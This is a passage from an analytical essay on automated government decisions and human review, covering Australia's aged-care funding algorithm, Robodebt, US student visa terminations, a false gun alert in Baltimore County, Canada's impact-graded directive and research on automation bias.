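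The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and an independent review of the algorithms is due in the first half of that year. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee called in late November for immediate legislation to let assessors override the tool. Yesil adds that an override would not fix the flaws in the software.

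### Control over the inputs

The department maintains people remain important to the process. At the Senate inquiry, David Pocock, an independent senator, asked what the point of a delegate was if they couldn't override the tool. Julia Atkinson, an official in the department, answered that the delegate checks that assessors have filled in the form properly. She said "the decision taken by the assessor is to run the algorithm" and to confirm that the answers accurately represent the person.

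That work can affect the result, but it gives assessors control over only one source of error, the answers they record. Suppose a man can wash and dress himself but often leaves the gas on. The algorithm puts him at level 3, but the assessor is sure he needs level 5. If she ticked the wrong box about his memory, she can correct it and run the algorithm again. If every answer is right, she can get him to level 5 only by recording something false, such as that he can't dress himself.

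Someone controls a decision if she can bring about the result she believes is right without recording anything she believes is false. By this test, Australia's assessors control which facts are recorded but not the funding level. Letting them compare results before and after an edit may make the problem worse, because they can learn which answers raise the funding. An assessor who is willing to exaggerate then has more influence over the funding than an honest one.

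American prosecutors and defence lawyers faced a similar temptation when federal sentencing guidelines were mandatory. The quantity of drugs could largely determine the sentencing range, so they sometimes bargained over what quantity to put in the record.

Australian assessors also can't use the inputs to convey a fact that the form has no place for. They can write notes in free-text fields, but the algorithm doesn't use them, so the notes can't change the funding. Atkinson said the notes help assessors write a support plan once the funding level is known. A German taxpayer, by contrast, can bring an official into the case by writing in the free-text field.

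Giving an official control over the facts alone can be acceptable. New York's technician decides whether the photographs show a violation but can't change the $50 penalty, and few people would want her to. The penalty is set in a public statute and is the same for everyone. Care needs vary much more, and the rules for home-care funding were harder to find. In an internal email from October 2025, a department official wrote that the Aged Care Rules set out the algorithm's first two layers but not the equations for the third, the compounding factors. An applicant therefore couldn't work out her funding level just by reading the law.

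Even the legal basis for the ban on overrides was hard to see. The department relied on section 81-10 of the Rules, which it said did not allow a continuing home-care level different from the tool's result. In *Senate Speech* (2026), Scarr, a senator who sat on the committee that had examined the Rules, objects that the section doesn't mention overrides. Scarr found the explicit ban on page 37 of a user guide. A rule can leave officials no choice without using the word "override", so the department may be right about the law. But a parliament can't properly consider removing human judgement if the committee examining the rules doesn't realise that they remove it.

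The best arrangement for a decision like this is probably to let assessors override the algorithm if they record a written reason. The department could then see which assessors override it unusually often and in which kinds of case many assessors do so. Frequent overrides for people with dementia, for example, would suggest a fault in the algorithm.

Ruston's bill would let assessors overturn results that underestimate a person's needs or priority, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. An override that works only in this direction protects applicants from a harsh assessor, but it would tend to raise spending and could bring back some of the old differences between regions. The government could test for these effects by first allowing overrides in some randomly chosen areas and comparing costs, consistency and hospital admissions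 with those elsewhere.

### Who made the decision in law

When a statute gives a power to an official and a computer produces the result, a court may have to decide whether the official made a decision at all. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian federal appeals court held that no one had made a decision.

Pintarich owed tax and interest. A tax officer entered some details into a computer system, which produced a standard letter. The letter offered to settle the debt for a lump sum of about A$839,000, including estimated interest. Pintarich borrowed money and paid on time. The tax office later said the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest.

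The tax office had the power to waive the interest, so the question was whether the letter recorded a decision to do so. Two of the three judges held that a decision generally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and some outward expression of it. The officer had not considered whether to waive the interest, so there was no decision, and the tax office could still collect the interest.

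Judge Duncan Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to change as computers took over work that people used to do. If an official letter counts as a decision only when someone has thought about its contents, the person who receives it can't tell whether to rely on it, because they have no way to know what happened inside the office.

The majority's reasoning makes some sense where the law requires an official to exercise discretion, because a computer error shouldn't necessarily give away public money. But it puts the risk of the error on the person least able to detect it. It also fits poorly with deliberate automation, because if a decision requires a mental process, then the better the automation works, the fewer decisions people can rely on or appeal against.

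British taxpayers raised the opposite argument. The law let "an officer of the Board" require someone to file a tax return, but HMRC, the UK tax authority, used a computer to send the notices requiring returns. Two taxpayers, Rogers and Shaw, had received penalties for filing late. A lower tribunal decided in their favour because HMRC had not shown that an officer had given them the notices.

In *HMRC v Rogers and Shaw* (2019), the Upper Tribunal allowed HMRC's appeals, holding that a notice did not have to identify the officer who gave it and that a notice HMRC issued under an officer's authority could be enough. Parliament then removed most of the remaining doubt with section 103 of the Finance Act 2020, which lets HMRC itself carry out an officer's functions, by computer or otherwise. The section applies to the past as well as the future, except in cases that courts or tribunals had decided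 before 11 March 2020.

Both tax authorities won, even though one relied on the absence of human thought and the other argued that no particular human was necessary. The results are compatible in law because a routine notice to file a return doesn't require the kind of judgement that waiving interest does. But they are uncomfortable for taxpayers, who can be penalised for ignoring a computer-generated notice, yet can find that the government isn't bound by a computer-generated letter in their favour.

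### Deemed decision-makers

Australian law can avoid the problem in *Pintarich* by "deeming", which means attributing a machine's decision to a named official. For example, section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the head of the responsible department arrange for a computer program to make decisions, which the law then treats as the department head's own.

Deeming is useful in practice because it establishes that a decision exists, so the person affected can rely on it, and provides someone to answer an appeal. If a deeming provision had covered the letter to Pintarich, he would have had a much stronger case.

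But deeming doesn't ensure that anyone can correct a wrong decision. That requires a separate power to substitute a new one, and such powers can be narrow. Section 495B of Australia's Migration Act lets the minister replace certain computer-made decisions with more favourable ones, but only if the program was not functioning correctly. The minister could not use this power to replace a bad decision made by a program that worked as intended. Under OPC's drafting guidance, agencies should consider whether people can appeal against a substituted decision, since it may also be wrong.

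Responsibility can easily fall on the wrong person. In aged care, the delegate legally makes the funding decision but cannot choose a different funding level. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports criticism of the department for blaming assessors when the tool produced inappropriate results. It is fair to blame an assessor who entered a wrong answer, but if the answers were right, the fault lies with whoever designed or approved the algorithm. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), the commissioners place responsibility with the public institutions that design and implement such systems.

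Deeming therefore assigns responsibility without ensuring that anyone exercises it. It is better to hold a minister or head of department responsible than a delegate, because they can have the algorithm changed or withdrawn. They can't consider 200,000 assessments a year, but parliament can require them to measure how many are wrong and to answer for the result. Somebody who has met the applicant also needs the power to correct an individual case, because fixing the algorithm next year won't help an applicant who needs more care now.

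## Action: penalties that take effect without a person

An error in a file usually does little harm until someone acts on it. The misread plate in San Francisco did Denise Green no harm until officers surrounded her car. Once an agency mistakenly takes away someone's money, legal status or liberty, that person suffers the harm while trying to get the mistake corrected. The last step of the process therefore needs its own test, even if an accurate machine made the decision behind it.

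Carrying out a decision often takes no judgement. For example, an official doesn't need to put each New York traffic notice into its envelope. A person is useful at this step only if they can stop an action that shouldn't go ahead. Whether that is worth the cost depends on how severe the action is, how easily it can be reversed, and the delay involved.

### Severity, reversibility and delay

Severity is how much harm a wrongful action does to the person affected. It depends on the person's circumstances as well as the size of the penalty, since a deduction that one person hardly notices can leave another unable to pay the rent. An agency often can't tell these people apart, so it should judge severity by the effect on the poorest people the action is likely to affect. If the harm would be minor even for them, the machine can act unchecked.

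Reversibility is how fully a later correction can restore someone's position. A refund makes up for most of the harm from a small fine, but nobody can give back a night in jail. The harm from one wrongful action can be written as:

harm = h × t + u

Here h is the harm done each week while the action stands, t is the number of weeks until someone corrects it, and u is the harm that remains after the correction. Faster appeals reduce t but leave u unchanged. The agency can act first and correct its mistakes later if u is close to zero, but if u is large, only a check before the action will help.

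A delay between a decision and its taking effect gives the person a chance to object before she suffers any harm, as long as she knows about the decision. An agency that gives a month's notice can therefore leave more to the machine than one that acts the same day. But notice does little for people who have moved, are ill or can't understand the letter, so it is a poor substitute for a check when the penalty is severe.

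When an action can't wait for a person, the machine should take the mildest step that contains the danger. An ignition interlock, for example, keeps a drunk driver's car from starting, without arresting anyone.

Automation also increases the number of people an error can reach before anyone notices it. An official who misunderstands a rule might send 20 wrong demands a week. If a program sends 20,000 a week and the agency takes ten weeks to find the fault, 200,000 people receive a wrong demand. The agency may not have enough staff to withdraw them all quickly, even if each one is easy to withdraw.

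### How Robodebt worked

Australia ran the Robodebt scheme from about July 2015 to November 2019 to recover welfare overpayments. The judge who approved the latest compensation settlement describes how the scheme worked in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

The government took a person's income from tax office records and spread it evenly over the period it covered. The scheme then compared this assumed fortnightly income with what the person had reported to the welfare agency. Any discrepancy suggested an overpayment.

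Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. She correctly reports no earnings while on benefits. Her annual income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified version of the real rules), applying that average to her fortnights on benefits produces a false overpayment of A$200 each fortnight. She is left with a debt of A$2,600, although she owes nothing. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings, and people who move in and out of work are especially likely to need benefits.

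It is reasonable to flag a mismatch like this. Before Robodebt, staff investigated such mismatches themselves, reportedly about 20,000 a year. The scheme removed most of this work and instead required the recipient to explain the discrepancy, which could mean finding payslips from a job she had left years earlier. If she didn't provide enough information, the department decided she owed the money. It treated someone who never saw the letter the same as someone who had no explanation.

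This reversed the burden of proof. Normally, a government that claims a debt has to show that the debt exists. Under the scheme, the government made an assumption about a person's income and left her to disprove it. It then collected the money from her later benefits, tax refund or bank account.

The law required officials to use what a person had actually earned or received in each fortnight, so income averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government's lawyers had raised this concern in late 2014, before the scheme began. In February 2015, officials told ministers that the law would have to change. By early March, the proposal prepared for the cabinet stated that no legislation was needed. It didn't mention averaging and falsely claimed that the department would assess income the same way as before.

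The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

A first settlement of A$112 million followed in 2021. The claimants sought to reopen the case after a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, uncovered thousands of new documents. They alleged that senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. On 23 June 2026 the court approved a second settlement worth up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. About 125,000 people had registered claims, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

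The New Daily puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is close to the sum of the two settlements and the unlawful debts, so most of it seems to be money the government was never entitled to claim. The cabinet had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

Robodebt also shows that a debt can be harder to reverse than it looks. The government could refund the money, but the judge noted many documented cases of deaths connected to the debts. The new settlement covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after such a death. Some individually assessed claims may not be paid until July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

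### What automation caused

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that removing the human element at the outset was "a key factor in the harm", according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. But much of the harm came from the averaging rule, which would have been just as unlawful if officials had applied it by hand. Some officials had used averaging before 2015.

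The department could have calculated debts lawfully with the same software if it had used each person's actual fortnightly earnings. Staff hired to approve every debt would have approved the same wrong debts if they had followed the averaging rule. Human review would have helped only if the reviewers had been able to reject that rule or obtain the missing payslips.

Automation let the department contact far more people. LSJ, an Australian law journal, reports that the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week in the weeks before Christmas 2016. If the earlier figure for manual investigations is right, the department was contacting as many people each week as it had previously investigated in a year. Doing that many investigations by hand would have cost far more, and some staff would probably have noticed that the calculations didn't match people's payslips.

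Reversing the burden of proof was a separate choice that software doesn't require, since a program could just as easily have closed every case in which nobody replied. People in the department also decided to keep the scheme going after tribunals had repeatedly rejected averaging.

A debt could be unlawful even if the person did owe money. When the department recalculated the debts properly, some people in the class action still owed something, and a few may have owed more than it had taken. So not all 433,000 cases were mistakes about whether an overpayment had occurred, but the government still needed lawful evidence of the amount before it collected anything.

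The Royal Commission's main recommendation on automation, number 17.1, was that the government consider legislating a consistent framework for automated services. Under it, people would have a clear way to seek review and a plain explanation of how the system works, and independent experts could examine its rules and algorithms. The Commission also wanted a body to monitor automated decisions. The government accepted all the recommendations at least in principle and promised to consider such a law, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. An April 2026 commentary in The New Daily complained that nothing had changed on these two points. Kate Chaney's September bill was an attempt to fill the gap.

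The recommendation would have made averaging easier to discover, but a framework for automation can't by itself stop a government from automating an unlawful rule. To prevent that, someone has to check the rule's legal basis before the first letter goes out, and ministers must not be able to hide the result.

### The student visa terminations

In spring 2025, the US government terminated the records of thousands of foreign students in SEVIS, the database that tracks their immigration status. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment* (2025) contains an account by Andre Watson, a Department of Homeland Security official.

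The department ran just under 1.3 million students' names in batches through a national crime database and got more than 16,000 hits. After staff removed false matches, it sent just over 6,400 names to the State Department. The crime database includes missing persons and people who were arrested but never charged, so a correct match didn't mean a student had committed a crime.

Watson sent one batch of 735 names on the afternoon of 1 April. The State Department replied within 24 hours, separating students with valid visas from those without. Fifteen minutes later, or about 1.2 seconds per student, a Homeland Security official ordered the termination of every student's record.

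Watson testified that his staff had reviewed the hits case by case. Between 10 and 20 employees, with help from contractors, worked on the project for two to three weeks and sorted the hits by charge and outcome. But the American Institute of Physics notes in *Visa and immigration policy* that it is unclear whether this review spared anyone.

Mansi Reddy Bushireddy, a computer science graduate from India, was one of those affected. Prosecutors had dismissed a shoplifting charge against her in 2023 after she completed a course and community service, and the spreadsheet recorded the charge as "DISMISSED". Students can lose their status if they are convicted of a violent crime that carries a possible sentence of more than a year, but her case met none of those conditions. In *Bushireddy v. Lyons*, a judge of the same court ruled in March 2026 that the termination was arbitrary and capricious.

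The name matching was fairly accurate. A later check found 23 cases in which the government had matched a student to the wrong person, equivalent to about 0.4% of the names sent to the State Department. The main error was treating an entry in a database as a reason to end someone's status. People carried out that step, so the process was not fully automated, but a list of machine matches let them act against thousands of students without considering each one. Unlike Robodebt, which had too few people in the process, this case had enough people, but they didn't apply the legal test.

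Government officials described a termination as a "red flag" that would prompt a university to check the student's status. The judge in Bushireddy's case rejected the argument that a termination had no legal consequences, because the department told students in her position, on its own website, to apply for reinstatement or leave the country immediately. If universities, employers and the police treat a database entry as a final decision, it needs the same checks as a final decision, whatever the agency calls it.

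Delay would have helped these students a great deal. Neither Bushireddy nor Akshar Patel, the plaintiff at the hearing, received any warning. Nothing about Patel's case was urgent. His only record was a dismissed reckless driving charge, which he had already disclosed to the government. Judge Ana Reyes pointed out that if he had received a letter first, he or his lawyers could have explained that he was in the country lawfully.

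Changing a database entry back is easy, but it doesn't reverse everything other people did because of that entry. The government began restoring the records on 25 April, after many courts had ordered it to do so. But it couldn't delete the history of the termination from the system, and it didn't restore the visas that the State Department had revoked. Students without a visa can stay, but if they go home, they need a new one to return. In July 2026, the court in *Mashatti v. Lyons* (2026) found that another student's case was not moot, for similar reasons.

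### The cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, software scanning school cameras flagged a possible gun outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The student, Taki Allen, was holding a bag of crisps. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the sequence of events:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The software, Omnilert, issues an alert |
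| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Safety staff and a police official review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives |

Police drew their guns on Allen. In a lawsuit filed on 17 November 2026, he and three other Black teenagers allege that officers also handcuffed and searched them. They want compensation and a ban on the system until there are adequate procedures for checking alerts and communicating cancellations, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, one of the groups representing them.

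Human reviewers recognised the false positive within two minutes, 17 minutes before police arrived, but nothing connected their cancellation to the police response. Fifteen people received the alert, according to The Baltimore Banner's account of a state inspector general's investigation. The principal opened the text message on a phone, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image, but did not notice the cancellation until after speaking to the police.

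Reviewers need to be able to stop the action as well as the alert. One way is to send the alert only to them until they confirm it. The inspector general recommended reconsidering how many people receive alerts, and having staff use the Omnilert app so that everyone sees the same information. The officers were responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. As in Green's case, a machine's guess had become more convincing as people passed it on. Dispatchers could also ask whether a report comes from the system and look up its current status.

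There isn't always time for a long review before sending the police, because someone with a real gun could kill within minutes. But fewer than 1% of the system's thousands of alerts required contacting the police, so a two-minute human check seems well worth the delay, particularly as an armed response is dangerous too.

The inspector general concluded that the software had shown no bias, because it considers objects and not a person's race. That reasoning is weak, because software that ignores race can still make more errors with images of dark-skinned people. Only comparing its error rates across skin tones could show whether it is biased.

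### Conviction by consent

In England and Wales, the *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022* would let a defendant accept an automatic online conviction for certain minor offences. She would plead guilty on a website, which would then convict her and impose a penalty fixed in advance. Fair Trials (2022), a campaign group, explains that the procedure involves no court and covers only offences that a magistrates' court would normally handle and that can't lead to prison.

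*The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 (Commencement No. 4) Regulations 2023* brought the procedure into force in November 2023. But ministers also have to specify the offences and penalties, and they appear not to have done so. The procedure is therefore probably not in use.

The Ministry of Justice stressed that the process would be voluntary and that no computer or algorithm would sentence anyone, according to Legal Futures' *Computer says 'guilty'*. This is fair about the choice of penalty, because the government would set one for each offence. Defendants would also pay a surcharge, standard costs and sometimes compensation, such as for an unpaid train fare. A fixed penalty can't be adjusted for the defendant's income, which courts usually consider when they set a fine.

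Consent makes the procedure much safer than Robodebt. The defendant often knows more about what happened than any camera or official, and her plea supplies evidence that the machine lacks. She also has to consent actively. If she does nothing, her case goes through the ordinary procedure, whereas Robodebt treated silence as grounds for a debt.

A guilty plea doesn't prove guilt. Suppose the automatic penalty is £200. Contesting the charge would cost the defendant £100 in lost wages, and she thinks there is a 20% chance of losing and having to pay £600. The expected cost of contesting is £100 + 0.2 × £600 = £220, so she would expect to save £20 by pleading guilty, even if she is innocent and will probably win. Raising the cost of contesting a charge therefore makes a guilty plea weaker evidence of guilt.

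Consent also requires understanding. Lawyers worried that fare evasion might be unsuitable for automatic penalties, and the ministry acknowledged the concern. A passenger whose phone died with her ticket on it may plead guilty because she couldn't show it, without knowing whether she has a defence. She may not realise that she is accepting a criminal conviction rather than paying a late fare. JUSTICE (2022), a law reform charity, thought the bill opened the way to a radical change in criminal justice.

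Reversing a mistaken plea could be difficult. The Act rules out an ordinary appeal to the Crown Court against the automatic conviction or penalty, although a magistrates' court can set either aside if it is unjust. Consent is a good reason to let a machine impose a small, fixed penalty if the website explains the possible defences, contesting is cheap and the defendant has a few weeks to withdraw her plea. Consent would not justify an automatic prison sentence, because someone under pressure might agree to one.

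### Canada's graded approach

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, requires federal departments to assess a system's impact before they use it, including how severe and reversible its effects would be. The impact level determines whether a machine can make the final decision.

| Level | Impact | Duration and reversibility | Who may make the final decision |
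|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Brief and reversible | Machine or person |
| II | Moderate | Short-term and probably reversible | Machine or person |
| III | High | Ongoing and hard to reverse | Person |
| IV | Very high | Permanent and irreversible | Person |

The assessment considers effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, and on the environment. Requirements for expert review and explanation tend to get stricter at higher levels. This is better than a single rule for all automated decisions because it puts human effort where mistakes do the most damage.

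Departments find the level by completing a questionnaire that scores the system's impact as a percentage of the maximum. Scores above 50% put it at level III or IV. If the department has taken enough measures to reduce risk, the scoring method cuts the impact score by 15%. A system that scores 58% would then drop to about 49%, or level II, and would no longer need a person to make the final decision. Consultation and testing can reduce the chance of a mistake, but they don't reduce the harm of losing a benefit. It would be safer to let these measures reduce other requirements and to keep the human decision for any system with a high original score.

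A department also fills in its own questionnaire. Under a similar rule in Australia, the officials behind Robodebt could have described its debts as moderate and refundable, which would have let the machine decide. They had already given the cabinet a false account of how the scheme worked. An outside body should therefore check the answers for any system that can take money from people on low incomes.

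The student visa terminations reveal a different gap, because an official who approves 735 terminations in 15 minutes could formally meet the requirement for a human final decision. At levels III and IV, the department should have to show that the official considered each case and could have decided it differently.

### Small fines and a lost licence

Grading can also fail when small penalties add up to a large one. In Queensland, a driver caught holding a phone receives a fine and four demerit points, and a second offence within a year brings eight more. An ordinary driver can lose her licence for twelve points in three years, so two photographed offences may be enough. In many American states, an unpaid fine can also lead to a suspended licence, and a driver who keeps driving to work can then be arrested.

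Suppose an agency rates each fine as level I or II and lets a machine issue it. Another program adds up the driver's points and suspends her licence when the total reaches 12. If the agency treats the suspension as simple arithmetic, nobody will consider whether she should lose her licence. Canada's directive doesn't govern Queensland's fines, but any system that rates decisions one at a time could have the same problem.

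The risk of error also grows. If 2% of fines are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of two fines is wrong is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. Cancelling either fine would leave her below 12 points. But the errors may well be linked. If her brother regularly drives her car and she doesn't realise that she has to name him as the driver, both fines could be wrong for the same reason.

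She may also have had little reason to contest the first fine, since paying it could have been cheaper than taking a day off work. She has more reason once her licence depends on it, but by then the deadline to contest it may have passed. An official therefore needs to decide on the suspension separately, and should be able to reopen the earlier fines even if the driver has already paid them.

Having an official review each suspension need not be expensive. Queensland issued 114,000 camera fines for phones and seatbelts in 2024. If 2% of them led to a suspension, officials would have about 2,300 cases to consider, compared with the 137,000 potential offences the Revenue Office reviewed that year. Drivers should receive notice before the suspension starts, and the agency could let them keep driving while an official looks at the photographs, unless their record suggests they are an immediate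 danger.

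## Human review before a decision takes effect

An official who reviews every licence suspension protects drivers only if she is able and willing to stop one. Agencies often answer doubts about their software by saying that a person approves each decision, but that approval can take anywhere from about a second to several minutes.

Meaningful review requires authority to refuse, enough time, information beyond the machine's output, and a real chance that the reviewer will refuse. The officials who issue Australia's home-care decisions lack that authority because they can't change the funding level. The official who terminated 735 students' records in 15 minutes had the authority but took far too little time. In Denise Green's case, the dispatcher who confirmed that the plate was wanted knew only the number the plate reader had supplied.

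How likely a reviewer is to refuse a machine's recommendation depends on habits and incentives as well as formal powers. She may stop looking closely after approving 5,000 correct flags in a row, or if her manager questions every refusal but never an approval. For this reason, *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) judges whether oversight is real or nominal by how often reviewers reject the machine's recommendations.

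A reviewer's rejection rate means little unless the agency also knows how often the machine is wrong. A reviewer who rejects 1% of flags is doing badly if 20% of the flags are mistakes. If only 0.1% are mistakes, at least nine out of ten of her rejections are wrong. The agency can test her by adding cases to her queue that it already knows the answers to. If she approves the flags on 30 out of 100 photographs of drivers who were in fact holding wallets, she is missing about 30% of errors of that kind.

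### Forty cases a day or 2.7 million a year

Hartzog and colleagues quote an interview with Steve Silva, a police officer in Modesto, California, who personally approved every ticket from the city's red-light cameras. The camera contractor sent him about 40 cases each morning. He checked that the car was over the line, the light was red, the photograph was clear and the driver matched the licensing records. This took him a few hours a day, and he rejected about 20% of the cases, giving drivers the benefit of any doubt.

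If "a few hours" means three, Silva spent about four and a half minutes on each case. In Queensland, the camera vendor's staff carried out 2.7 million reviews in 2024. At 10 seconds each, these would take 7,500 hours, or four or five full-time employees. At Silva's pace, they would take 202,500 hours, or about 120 full-time employees.

Most of those reviews don't need Silva's pace, because the vendor's staff can only drop a case or pass it on. A quick look is enough to discard a photograph of an empty hand. The 137,000 cases that reached the state's Revenue Office need more care because they can end in a fine. If two officials each spent four and a half minutes on every case, the work would take about 20,550 hours, or 11 minutes of staff time for each fine. That seems a reasonable workload, so the number of flags doesn't justify rushing the final check.

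Some agencies have too few staff to review even the cases that matter. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this problem for SNAP, the main American food-benefit programme. Software flags possible errors before the agency authorises a payment, but the flags have no natural order, so the agency must choose which to review first. The simulation assumes that a review corrects a real error only 80% of the time.

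The same study contrasts these flags, which identify a possible error, with risk scores, which leave the reviewer to search for problems that may not exist. A specific flag saves her time, but it may lead her to overlook an error that the software missed.

Adding a second reviewer helps less when both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If each independently misses 20% of errors, only 4% get past both. But if 10 of every 100 errors look correct to everyone, and each reviewer independently misses 10 of the other 90, each still misses 20% overall and about 11% get past both.

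Reviewing is also tedious. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that monitoring a system for long periods can be monotonous and stressful and take experts away from the work they know best. An official who gives each image 10 seconds would see nearly 2,900 in an eight-hour day.

### How strong is automation bias?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing the other evidence. It can cause a reviewer to approve a false positive or to ignore a problem because the machine raised no alert. Hartzog and colleagues cite the law professor Danielle Citron, who describes research in which people relied on automated decisions even when they suspected a malfunction.

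Much of the evidence on human review comes from outside law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 study by Linda Skitka and colleagues, in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves. In a more recent experiment, 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. That figure doesn't show how often they were wrong, or whether they would have done better alone.

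The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work. So if an agency lets officials approve a fine with one click but requires a written explanation for rejecting it, it is encouraging them to approve.

Experiments on public decisions have produced weaker evidence of the bias. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. The last group were civil servants. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert, though they could have trusted both sources too much.

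In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The civil servants did not show this pattern. The experimenters suspected that they had been made more alert to discrimination by a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm. A separate experiment with 124 police officers likewise found no automation bias, but suggested that they trusted advice more when it agreed with their own judgement.

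A reviewer who resists the machine's advice may still fail to correct its errors. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a loan or a job. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done in an earlier task, such as adding numbers.

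About a third of the participants decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received recommendations from a "generic" program that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned this group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate.

Participants did not follow either program's advice very often, and they followed both equally often. Even when a program's overall grade for one applicant was two points higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following the advice every time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

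Even this weak influence changed the results. Participants who decided alone favoured women. Those who used the fair program showed no such preference, and those who used the generic one discriminated against women and Italians. Someone comparing two applicants at a time can't easily see a pattern that appears only over hundreds of choices. Reviewing decisions one at a time is therefore a poor check against discrimination, even when reviewers know the risk.

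In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the machine. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers such guidance, showing them data on their own performance, and monitoring the outcomes of their decisions.

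Training may help with errors that are visible in a single case. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 236 West Point cadets had to identify a target in a hypothetical military task, then could change their answer after receiving advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The rate of automation bias was 3.9% among the cadets and 9.0% among 702 members of the public of similar age and education. West Point teaches its cadets about AI, but people who choose a military academy may differ from the public in other ways, so the experiment can't show that the teaching caused the lower rate.

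These mixed results may partly reflect who took part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine had used online crowd workers, who earned more by working faster and had no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing their usual kind of work found much weaker evidence or none. This is encouraging for review by a police officer like Silva, but an official with 10 seconds per image works under conditions closer to those of the crowd workers.

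A more accurate machine can also make its reviewers worse at catching its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a machine's error rate falls from 10% to 1% of flags, while the share of errors that reviewers miss rises from 20% to 60%. Wrongful approvals still fall, from 2% of flags to 0.6%, so the better machine is worth having. But the reviewers catch only 0.4 errors per 100 flags, down from 8. The agency should then ask whether the same staff would do more good elsewhere, since the reviewers' own mistakes count against review under the rule for referring cases to people.

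### Information the machine doesn't have

The strongest evidence that reviewers can catch a machine's mistakes comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse and neglect, with the help of a computer-generated risk score. For a time, the system miscalculated some of the scores it displayed. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that the workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

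The workers could compare the score with the caller's account and other records about the family. Anyone who had taken a call about a badly injured child would find a low score odd. Even a careful reviewer cannot notice this mismatch if she sees only the score.

According to the same study, time pressure and complex tasks can increase reliance on a machine, while having to answer for a decision can reduce it. An agency could apply this by asking reviewers to record their own answer before they see the machine's. That works well for photographs, where the question is whether the driver is holding a phone. It would take much longer for a long benefits file, so the agency might reserve this step for a random sample and for decisions that could leave someone without an income.

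### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency offers a rare comparison between real decisions made with and without people. In October 2013, it began using a system called MiDAS to look for fraud. When a claimant's records didn't match an employer's, the system sent her a questionnaire, often through an online account she no longer used. If she didn't answer in time, the system could find her guilty of fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits, and the state could take the money from her wages and tax refunds.

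The agency stopped making fully automatic findings in 2015 and later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from the period.

| How the agency made the finding | Number reviewed | Share wrong | Approximate number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

Human involvement may not account for the nearly 50% lower error rate, because the two groups of cases differed. Staff may have become involved more often when a claimant had replied, which would have given them more information. The software, like Robodebt, counted a failure to reply against the claimant. To measure the effect of human involvement, the agency would have needed to randomly assign similar cases to staff or to the software.

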